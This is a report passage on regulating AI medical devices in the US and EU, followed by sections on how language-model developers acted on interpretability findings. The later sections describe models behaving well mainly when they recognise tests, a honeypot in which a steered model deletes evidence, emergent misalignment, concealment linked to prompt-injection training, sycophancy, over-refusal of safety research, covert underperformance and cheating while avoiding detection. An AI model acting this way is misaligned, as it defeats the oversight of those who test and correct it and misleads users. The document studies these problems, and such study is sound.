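The EU's Medical Device Regulation is broader. Its definition of an incident covers inadequate information from the manufacturer as well as malfunctions, and an incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. It must report less serious incidents only if they become significantly more frequent or severe than expected and could change the product's balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer can notice such a trend in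 false alarms only if clinics tell it about them.

In the United States, a company that corrects or removes a product to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The American term "recall" includes corrections made while the product stays in use, so a software update can be a recall. The table below shows how the rules would probably apply in specific cases.

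| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A study finds that ink causes false alarms, with no injured patient known | Probably no report | Probably no report, unless false alarms rise significantly |
| A study finds that a product misses collapsed lungs without a drain, with no injured patient known | Report if the misses count as a malfunction | Probably a report, because a patient might die |
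| A patient dies after staff relied on a missed collapse | Manufacturer and hospital report | Manufacturer reports |
| The company changes the product to reduce a serious risk | Report within 10 working days | Report, normally before the change |

The last row has a gap. The FDA distinguishes between correcting a product that breaks the rules and improving one that already works as specified, and it does not count an improvement as a recall. If a manual warns against using the network on inked skin, the company can say that the network meets its specification and that retraining it to ignore ink is an improvement. The warning protects patients, but it can also keep the repair out of the public record.

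### What recall and incident records can show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices the agency had authorised. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate recall, so one underlying problem could count several times.

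Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route. But only 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year, so about 32 devices accounted for all 79 of these recalls.

Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. Another 44 involved lost or delayed functions, 14 physical hazards and 13 biochemical hazards. Manufacturers supplied these causes, and none of the categories concerns what a model relied on. A network misled by ink would count as a diagnostic or measurement error, as would a device with a badly calibrated sensor. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, and a company could well deliver a retrained network in such an update.

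The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, specialty and period of authorisation. Undetected shortcuts in some of these devices could explain the difference, but so could ordinary programming errors. The researchers suggest requiring tests on new patients, or authorisations that lapse unless the company supplies further data. Either measure could expose a cue that fails at other hospitals, but could still miss label leakage.

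Reports of individual incidents go into MAUDE, another public FDA database. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 of its reports about AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. In an earlier analysis of 266 reports, Lyell and colleagues (2023) found that problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of events. Such problems might include ink on a photograph, but also a blurred scan.

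A single report, however careful, could hardly identify a spurious cue. A doctor who removes a harmless mole learns from the laboratory that the alarm was false, but not what caused it. In the Heidelberg study, ink accounted for 41 of the 58 false alarms on marked moles, so even someone who knew this and could see ink in the photograph would be only about 71% sure that it had caused a particular false alarm. Running the same software version on a picture of the same mole without ink would come much closer to settling the question, but incident reports seldom include even the original picture.

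Public records therefore cannot show how often spurious cues lead to recalls or injuries. It would be wrong to infer from the 109 recalls for diagnostic error that cues are common, or to infer that they are harmless because no recall has been attributed to one. Even less information is available for the EU, which has no public collection of individual incident reports like the American one.

### When a changed model needs a new American submission

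Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company then needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use.

FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order on skin lesion software, shows most clearly how this applies to a neural network. The agency expects that changes to the algorithm would likely need a new 510(k). Its examples are expanding or modifying the training data, changing the threshold, and adding, removing or modifying an output.

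Those examples cover all the obvious repairs for ink. Retraining on inked pictures changes the training data, raising the threshold is listed explicitly, and a check that withholds the score when it detects ink modifies the output. The examples do not include adding a warning to the manual, so the American rules give manufacturers another reason to warn users instead of changing the model.

The review still serves a purpose because, as the repair experiments showed, a retrained network may keep using the old cue or rely more on another. Without the review, a company might replace a fault that doctors know about with one they don't.

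In December 2022, Congress created a way to avoid repeated submissions. A company can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new 510(k), as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance for AI products, the agency recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

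### A plan for retraining against ink

Suppose a company preparing a US submission for a product like Moleanalyzer pro already knows that ink raises the scores. Its plan could work as follows.

1. Describe the change. The company will retrain the network on more pictures with surgical ink, so that ink no longer affects the score. The camera, the users, the purpose, the threshold and the form of the output will stay the same.
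2. Set rules for the data. Dermatologists will photograph each lesion before and after marking it, using several colours of ink and patients of every skin type for which the product is authorised. The company will lock away some of the lesions for testing, and nobody may train on them.
3. Set rules for retraining. Ink will appear equally often beside benign and malignant lesions. The company will state in advance which parts of the network it may alter and how it will choose the final version.
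4. Test the old and new networks on the locked lesions. The plan gives a pass mark for each test, fixed before anyone sees the results.
5. Release the new version or stop. If it passes, the company gives it a new version number, tells users what has changed and updates the manual. If it fails any test, the old version and its warning stay in place.

The fourth step needs numbers. For the paired test, the company might photograph 400 benign moles with and without ink and allow no more than three to switch from "benign" to "malignant" when the ink is added. With three switches out of 400, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%:

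7.75 / 400 = 1.9%

Here 7.75 is the highest average number of events compatible with seeing only three, at that level of confidence. At the rate in the Heidelberg study, about 153 of the 400 would switch.

Melanomas need a separate pass mark, because a network that ignores ink may miss a few cancers that ink had helped the old version to flag. One melanoma in the Heidelberg set crossed the threshold only when there was ink beside it. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 90% on unmarked melanomas and limit how far sensitivity may fall below the old version's. It should also include paired tests for scale bars, hair and other known cues, because the ink may have been masking their influence.

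In the third part of the plan, the company would set out what could go wrong and which test would reveal it. The main benefit is fewer unnecessary excisions. The main risks are missed melanomas, a stronger response to some other cue, and doctors trusting the new version on kinds of marking that nobody tested, such as tattoos.

A plan like this helps only if the company thought of the cue beforehand. If the plan covers only ink, the company would need a new submission to retrain the model against scale bars. A plan that lists known artefacts, each with its own paired test, would have a better chance of authorisation than one covering any artefact the company discovers later, because the FDA could hardly judge the tests for a change that nobody has described.

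The plan also comes too late to speed up the first repair of a product already on sale. The company must submit the plan and wait for the FDA's decision, and it could submit the repaired network at the same time. An authorised plan does not remove the duty to report a correction that reduces a risk to health. It is not publicly known whether any company has an authorised plan that covers a spurious cue.

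### The 2026 order on skin lesion software

The FDA published the skin lesion order on 25 March 2026, and it took effect 30 days later. It applies to software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer to assess a lesion they already find suspicious. The order moved these products from class III, the highest-risk category, to class II. Companies used to need premarket approval, which involves detailed manufacturing information, often an inspection, and annual reports afterwards. They can now submit a 510(k), which usually takes less time.

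The FDA had proposed the move in June 2022 and put it to a panel of outside advisers that July. Most of the panel thought the agency needed more information on how the products perform in real use before it could set suitable conditions. The FDA disagreed, citing the approval file of MelaFind, one of the two products affected, as well as published studies and its own incident and recall databases. The databases are weak evidence about spurious cues, because a cue could cause errors for years without being recorded there as a cause.

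In exchange for the lighter review, companies must meet a set of conditions.

- Doctors must classify lesions more accurately with the product than without it.
- On its own, the product must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, such as melanomas, or the company must give a clinical justification for a lower figure.
- The company must analyse results by age, part of the body, skin type and other relevant clinical factors.
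- The label must give sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, results for each relevant subgroup, a description of the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and the product's known limitations.
- The company must collect data after launch, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is sufficient.

The order does not mention ink, skin markings, rulers or image artefacts, and it does not link the new rules to the Heidelberg ink study. Some of its general terms could still cover ink. Companies must show that results are repeatable across operators and in "challenging use conditions", and the agency counts use on lesions with "an unintended attribute" as a form of misuse. But a company could reasonably believe it had met every condition without photographing any inked moles.

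A sensitivity requirement would not expose the ink problem, because ink raises sensitivity. The network would have easily exceeded the 90% minimum on the marked pictures in Heidelberg. The order sets no minimum for specificity and requires only a clinical justification for the figure. The comparison of doctors with and without the product is more likely to reveal the fault, but only if the photographs in the trial contain as much ink as those in ordinary clinics. Careful investigators will photograph lesions before marking them, so their trial will miss the problem.

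It is also unclear how strictly the FDA will apply the 90% threshold. One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%, but the order does not adopt that wording. A product that finds 92 of 100 melanomas would pass if only the measured figure counts, but it would fail under the commenter's rule because its confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%. Moleanalyzer pro's 63.2% in the Queensland test would need a clinical justification under either reading.

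Data collected after launch may arrive slowly. The agency generally expects to approve the study protocol within 90 days of clearing the product. It usually expects the company to enrol half of the patients within 24 months of that approval, enrol all of them within 36, and submit the final report three months after the last patient's last visit. A fault that appears only in everyday use could therefore affect patients for more than three years before the study is complete, although the company must send progress reports every year. Even the completed study would not reveal an effect of ink unless somebody recorded which pictures contained it.

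Commenters worried that the FDA would no longer learn about small software changes, which companies had to report under the old system. The FDA replied that it did not need such information for products that only assist a trained doctor. This argument is reasonable for a redesigned menu, but for a neural network it depends on the company correctly judging which changes are small before the agency sees anything.

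### European rules on changed devices

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices above the lowest-risk class. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For class IIa software, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines a sample of the products, and the manufacturer must tell it about planned substantial changes. A manufacturer should expect to discuss a retrained classifier with its notified body before releasing it.

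Products still on sale under the older European directives can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or purpose. EU guidance generally counts a changed algorithm as significant. A company that retrains such a product would need a certificate under the current regulation before selling the new version. Getting one can take a year or more. The guidance makes an exception for corrections that a national authority has assessed and accepted, which gives the company a practical reason to report the fault.

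The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, adds further duties, but makers of diagnostic software don't have to meet them yet. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, which covers most diagnostic software. Under the original text, the high-risk duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to 2 August 2028.

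Several of the duties apply directly to spurious cues. Manufacturers will have to examine their training data for biases that could affect health, test the system for accuracy and robustness, and build in automatic logging. The instructions for use must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, so a manufacturer that knows scale bars cause false alarms would probably have to mention them there. Hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which would help with a look-back on recent cases but not with one covering several years.

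Under the Act, a change that the manufacturer foresaw and documented at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment. This provision resembles the American change control plan, but the Medical Device Regulation, which continues to apply alongside the Act, has no explicit equivalent. A plan for retraining the model to ignore ink might therefore satisfy the Act and still have to go to the notified body under the Regulation.

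The Act applies to products already on the market when its duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. A company can therefore postpone the new requirements by leaving a faulty network unchanged, as under the older directives. Makers of medical devices will still report injuries under the Medical Device Regulation, and will report separately under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

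These duties may not take effect for devices even in 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to devices, and the Commission would have to include those requirements in later device rules.

### Sepsis alerts and other hospital predictions

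American law excludes some medical software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative support for a healthcare facility, so it probably covers a model that predicts missed appointments. Another covers software that supports doctors' decisions, if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
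- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or test results.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Because of the first condition, software that reads X-rays or photographs of moles is always a device. A sepsis model that works from blood tests and occasional vital signs may meet the first two conditions, so whether it is a device depends on the remaining conditions.

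In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA said that any risk score for a specific disease fails the third condition. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency deleted that statement in January 2026. It also announced that it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog notes that the agency can withdraw this leniency at any time.

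Sepsis alerts are probably still regulated as devices. The FDA would leave alone software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events, for example, but would regulate the same software as a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert concerns the next few hours. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that remain devices. This is less certain than the list suggests, because the National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of its wording on time-critical decisions and may have kept the rest by mistake. The guidance is also not binding, and a hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed its alert.

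The fourth condition matters for label leakage. If a doctor could see that a score had risen because of her own antibiotic order, she would know to ignore the rise. She could have seen this with Epic's first model, but the second is much harder to interpret, and a list of inputs alone would not show which ones had raised the score.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a separate federal office, certifies hospital record software. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who developed and paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC has abolished both duties in its HTI-5 rule. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional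 watchdog, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the duties formally stand for a few more weeks.

Developers will also no longer have to review and update the information or their risk management practices as a condition of certification, in addition to no longer having to display the information (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion in the title is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

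ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic's blog post on medical AI, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports that most of the public comments on this part of the rule opposed it. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Their argument is stronger, because a purchasing committee has time to study a model's training data even if a doctor on a night shift does not.

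ONC's appeal to other regulators is also weak for many of these tools. Nonalgorithmic notes that much of the decision support in hospital records falls outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule might cover a score that ranks Black patients too low, but it would not help with a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as an input, because that is not discrimination.

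The old disclosures might not have revealed that input anyway. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from an association for health technology professionals, lists the types of data that developers had to disclose using: specific demographic data, social determinants of health, and health status or assessment data. An antibiotic order doesn't clearly belong to any of these, so a developer could perhaps have complied without mentioning it. The required information about validation would have been more useful, but only if the developer had excluded scores produced after treatment began from the validation.

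From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to get it through its contract with the developer. For a sepsis alert, the contract should require a list of every input that records a doctor's or nurse's decision, notice of every change to the model, and stored scores with the times of orders, so that the hospital can repeat the timing test after each update. It should also give the hospital the right to run the model on past records with the orders deleted.

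## What language model developers have done with interpretability findings

A hospital can ask the maker of a sepsis alert for a list of its inputs, but a large language model takes whatever text people give it. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, which only the developer can examine for most leading models. Most published findings about the inside of these models therefore come from the companies that sell them, mainly in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

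### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what they intended, by placing a model in an invented situation where it could do harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls some of these tests honeypots. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been passing trade secrets to students. Emails mention an upcoming compliance scan and a maintenance window when the model could delete the evidence without the deletion being logged.

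Such scenes often look contrived. If the model learned from similar scenes in training that refusing is the right answer, this look can be a spurious cue, like the ruler in the Stanford photographs. The contrived look predicts the right answer in the test but is missing from ordinary use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit of the model's internals before release, the first for a leading language model as far as the company knew. During training, the model had said increasingly often that it was being tested. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to label, and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On the misalignment tests, features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among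 those whose activity had grown most. For the honeypot tests, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the growth.

A feature that grows is no stronger evidence than a highlighted tag on a heat map, so the researchers suppressed the features to test whether they affected behaviour.

1. They chose 14 internal directions. Ten were features, and four came from subtracting the model's activity on one sentence from its activity on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".
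2. They subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activity at every word or part of a word. This is the edit a′ = a − λh that other researchers used on skin lesion networks. The strength was a matter of trial and error, since a weak edit changes nothing and a strong one produces gibberish.
3. They ran the tests again and counted misaligned actions and remarks about being tested.
4. They repeated this with ten random features at the same strength, in case any disturbance of that size had the same effect.

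Editing was meant to repair the skin lesion networks, but Anthropic used it to measure a cue's effect on a model. This was roughly equivalent to running a model on the same photograph without the ruler.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before suppression | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, with the strongest suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
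| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions reduced the remarks about testing. The random features reduced them less and led to no misaligned actions, so the 8–9% rate of misaligned actions is unlikely to be a side effect of disturbing the model.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots, so the strongest suppression reversed most of the new model's improvement on that test. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, it reversed only a small part of the improvement. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, which may be why suppression affected them most. These results are worst cases, since most of the 14 directions raised the honeypot figure to 5% or less.

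The audit also gave some evidence that the model could be aware of a test without saying so. In the trade secrets scene, the unedited model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", the model deleted them. They acknowledged that the edit might simply have damaged its reasoning, so they also examined 1,000 unedited responses from an earlier version. Among those that did not mention a test, the features predicted good or bad conduct only slightly better than chance, so the effect in normal operation was probably real but small.

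### Why Anthropic released the model

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and did not report retraining it in response to the finding. Its main argument was that even the worst version with awareness of being tested suppressed behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which people were already using. This is a reasonable way to judge a release, just as the case for switching off a hospital model depends on what would replace it. The comparison was also fairly demanding, because the researchers suppressed this awareness only in the new model.

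Supporting evidence came from Anthropic's staff, who had used early versions for programming. An automated monitor that read about 10% of the model's actions found no more worrying behaviour than before. In many of the less contrived tests, the model never remarked on being tested. When suppression did cause misbehaviour, the model was mostly following harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test merely made the model's ethical principles more prominent.

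Outside testers were less comfortable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that an early version of the new model mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When the institute asked the models directly whether a conversation was a test, the new model did no better than the old ones, so it had apparently become more likely to bring up the subject without getting better at detecting tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, saw very little deception but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason.

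Anthropic's immediate response was to change the tests. It added a filter that rejected implausible scenes; without the filter, the model's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the company left out the full results of three families of extreme scenarios because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. More realistic tests give a better estimate of how the model will behave, but they do not change the model.

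### Whether later training reduced the signal

Anthropic changed the training of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, by removing the kinds of data and exercises that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, including everything that resembled a honeypot. It only removed material and did not penalise the model for showing signs of awareness, since a penalty might have taught the model to hide them.

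The UK institute found that an early version of the model made fewer unprompted remarks about being tested, but the remarks became more frequent again as training went on and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's best guess was that they increased because it had also trained the model to think about why users make their requests, and testing the model is one plausible reason.

Suppressing the relevant directions now raised misaligned behaviour only slightly, and only in some tests. Random features had similar but weaker effects in the automated audits. Anthropic judged that awareness influenced this model's behaviour noticeably less than its predecessor's, but it used different directions and some different tests for the two models, and it called the comparison inexact. There was also no control version of Opus 4.5 trained with the suspect material left in. Developers are unlikely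 to train a leading language model twice to check one repair, although retraining a small image network can take minutes.

A fall in spoken remarks is poor evidence that the problem has gone, as the next model shows. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the UK institute reported these results for the three models.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
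| Recognised a single test conversation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often but was considerably better at recognizing them, so anyone who tracked only the mentions would have recorded a success.

Suppressing one direction in Opus 4.6 made it moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it. It then showed misaligned behaviour more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. This may mean the model is somewhat easier to misuse in real life than the tests suggest. It may also mean that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises a trick, in which case that suspicion would also protect it from real attempts to trick it.

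Anthropic then checked whether the suppression had removed the awareness. It used a tool that translates internal activity into sentences at 50 points in each response to a blackmail test. It counted a response as aware if any translation mentioned a test. Suppression almost eliminated the spoken remarks, but the share of responses with silent awareness stayed fairly high. The counting rule exaggerates that share, because if each translation had an independent 2% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the rule would count 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of responses as aware when none were. The result still weakens the evidence from the steering experiments, because a paired test is informative only if the cue is really absent from one half of the pair.

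Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how a translator of this kind works. One copy of the language model turns a list of internal numbers h into a text z, and another turns the text back into numbers ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, so the text has to carry information about h. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the numbers. They also invent details. On a given passage, a translation may have the theme right and the particulars wrong, so the researchers look for themes that recur and then check them by other means.

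Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this tool found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 16% of responses to a test of destructive actions during programming, on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference is informative because a tool that reported test awareness at random would have done so at similar rates everywhere. However, it is confounded, because both test sets consist of programming tasks and the real conversations came from a general chat service. The paper also includes a better comparison, in which rewriting the same test inputs to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness.

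Remarks about testing have since increased again. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic found more of them in that model than in Opus 4.7. The company responded by relying on pilot use by its staff and on simulated workspaces that it believed the model could not tell from real ones. Mowshowitz doubted that this counts as mitigation, and the doubt is fair, since both methods measure the model despite the problem rather than reducing it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company still underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the automated judges are also Claude models, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

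In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The effect on behaviour was still modest. Nine months and several models after the first audit, removing suspect training data had probably weakened the link between awareness of tests and behaviour in one model, but it had not eliminated the awareness.

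### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes may also give malicious advice about money or health. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)*, OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model.

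The researchers compared the models' features before and after the bad training, much as Anthropic compared early and late versions of Claude. Several of the features that had become more active corresponded to misaligned "personas", or kinds of character. The feature they called the toxic persona had the strongest effect. Adding it to a normal model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity reduced them. The same thing happened with bad data on several subjects besides code, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training.

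A few hundred good examples were enough to restore the language model's normal behaviour, and they did not have to concern alignment. Unlike Alavi's cat-and-dog network, which had no good features to recover, the language model had learned to behave well before the bad training. That training seems mainly to have strengthened a character that was already there.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a training collection for text that activated the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The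 search does not show that a model trained without those stories would lack the features.

The researchers had deliberately misaligned all of these experimental models, so they knew what fault they were correcting. A developer who finds a persona feature in a product would not know what had caused it, or whether training on a few hundred examples had fixed it beyond the questions tested. Monitoring the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before sampling the model's answers did, which is the most promising result for practical use. A developer could monitor the feature during training and pause to inspect the data if it indicated misalignment. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has done this for a model it later released.

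### Faults traced to training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. For example, the model replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English by someone who was drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

Anyone who read the answer could see the behaviour, so interpretability was needed only to explain it. The translator tool's output suggested that the model already represented the user as a Russian speaker within the first few words, before the vodka was mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a small paired test in which they changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, the model's activity represented the language long before the answer began.

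This led the researchers to faulty training data. Somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. English translated from Russian often keeps traces of Russian phrasing, and in the faulty pairs those traces would have predicted the language of the correct answer well. This is the language model finding most like the ruler beside a mole in skin-cancer images, and the remedy is just as simple, since developers can translate the answers or discard the pairs.

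Less is public about the repair than about the diagnosis. Anthropic's system card describes the language switching as a behavior of earlier versions, which implies that it had stopped or become rare before the release in February 2026. But the card doesn't identify the faulty data or report how often the model switched languages before and after the repair. The explanation appeared three months later, in the paper. Readers can reasonably believe that Anthropic fixed the problem, but they can't check how well the fix worked.

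In a second case, an automated auditor gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team in a scandal. The model ignored the results, which the user could not see, and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field. Anthropic traced this to deliberate training exercises that teach a model to disregard prompt injections, which are instructions or false information that an attacker hides in a web page or file. Consistent with this, features for prompt injection and for ignoring it were active at the relevant moments.

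A feature for holding back one's true thoughts also appeared. The same combination appeared in several ordinary training records, for example when the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. The benign explanation was therefore correct but incomplete. The internal evidence showed that the training had linked a useful habit with concealment, which behaviour alone would not have revealed. Anthropic called this undesirable and said such training needed more research. It reported no change to Opus 4.5 itself.

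Internal evidence has also cleared a model of suspected deception. Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results. When a calculator returned 492 and the correct answer was 491, the model claimed that the calculator had returned 491, and features for deception were active. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outweighed the calculator's. The deception features became active only after the model had written the number. An investigator who looked only at which features were active could have mistaken a reaction to the error for its cause.

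A fault can also become rarer without disappearing from the model entirely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment. Anthropic believed this happened because many of the experiment's published conversations had ended up in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally did the same. The final version did so much more rarely, although Anthropic had done nothing specific to fix it. But when the final version answered the same prompt normally, the translator tool's output still mentioned Jones Foods. Under the repair tests for image models, the final version's behaviour would pass, but the fault would still need investigation.

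Anthropic also used features to search for causes nobody had suspected. During the training of Opus 4.6, it monitored features linked to evaluation awareness and found them active for good reason in about one in 1,000 records. Some of these records came from exercises meant to discourage flattery, and others came from broken tasks, such as a query to an empty database or a request to prove a false theorem. A developer could repair the broken tasks with little effort, but Anthropic did not report doing so.

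### Faults that people noticed in the model's behaviour

The best-known withdrawal of a language model, OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of an update to GPT-4o, did not involve interpretability. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update, released late that month, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. Users complained within days. OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions and then, from 28 April, restored the previous version.

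In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. People like being agreed with, so ratings are a flawed measure of a good answer, much as medical bills are a flawed measure of how sick a patient is. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but a trial with users and the formal tests, none of which measured flattery, had looked good. OpenAI could restore the old version quickly, without having to be right about the cause, because that version was ready and people already knew how it behaved.

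OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case before a release in 2026, in which a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited use by staff in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It checked its changes partly with the new tests, which is the right place to start, though a model can pass them and still fail in a new way.

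The most thoroughly checked repair in these records also began with observed behaviour, when the UK institute told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused many legitimate requests to help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem, wrote a test for it and reduced refusals from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The institute found a smaller drop on its own tasks, from 60% for Opus 4.5 to 26% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic used internal features only to examine the remaining refusals. This analysis suggested that the model really did classify those requests as harmful and was not making up an excuse.

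Covert underperformance is harder to detect than an open refusal. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that this was already happening on safety tasks the model disliked. The same system card describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm and the monitoring of its written reasoning as an additional layer. If Williams was right, the model's alignment had already partly failed, and OpenAI could not rely on monitoring to reveal it.

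### Whether internal evidence has stopped a release

There is no public record of a developer stopping or delaying a release solely because of evidence from a model's internals. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and paused its long-task model because of their observed behavior. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026, citing the large increase in its capabilities, although its researchers had also found that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task.

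Evidence from a model's internals has so far had its strongest effect on the next model. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 helped persuade Anthropic to remove material from the training of Opus 4.5, which was released two months after Sonnet 4.5. The audit did not delay the release of Sonnet 4.5 itself.

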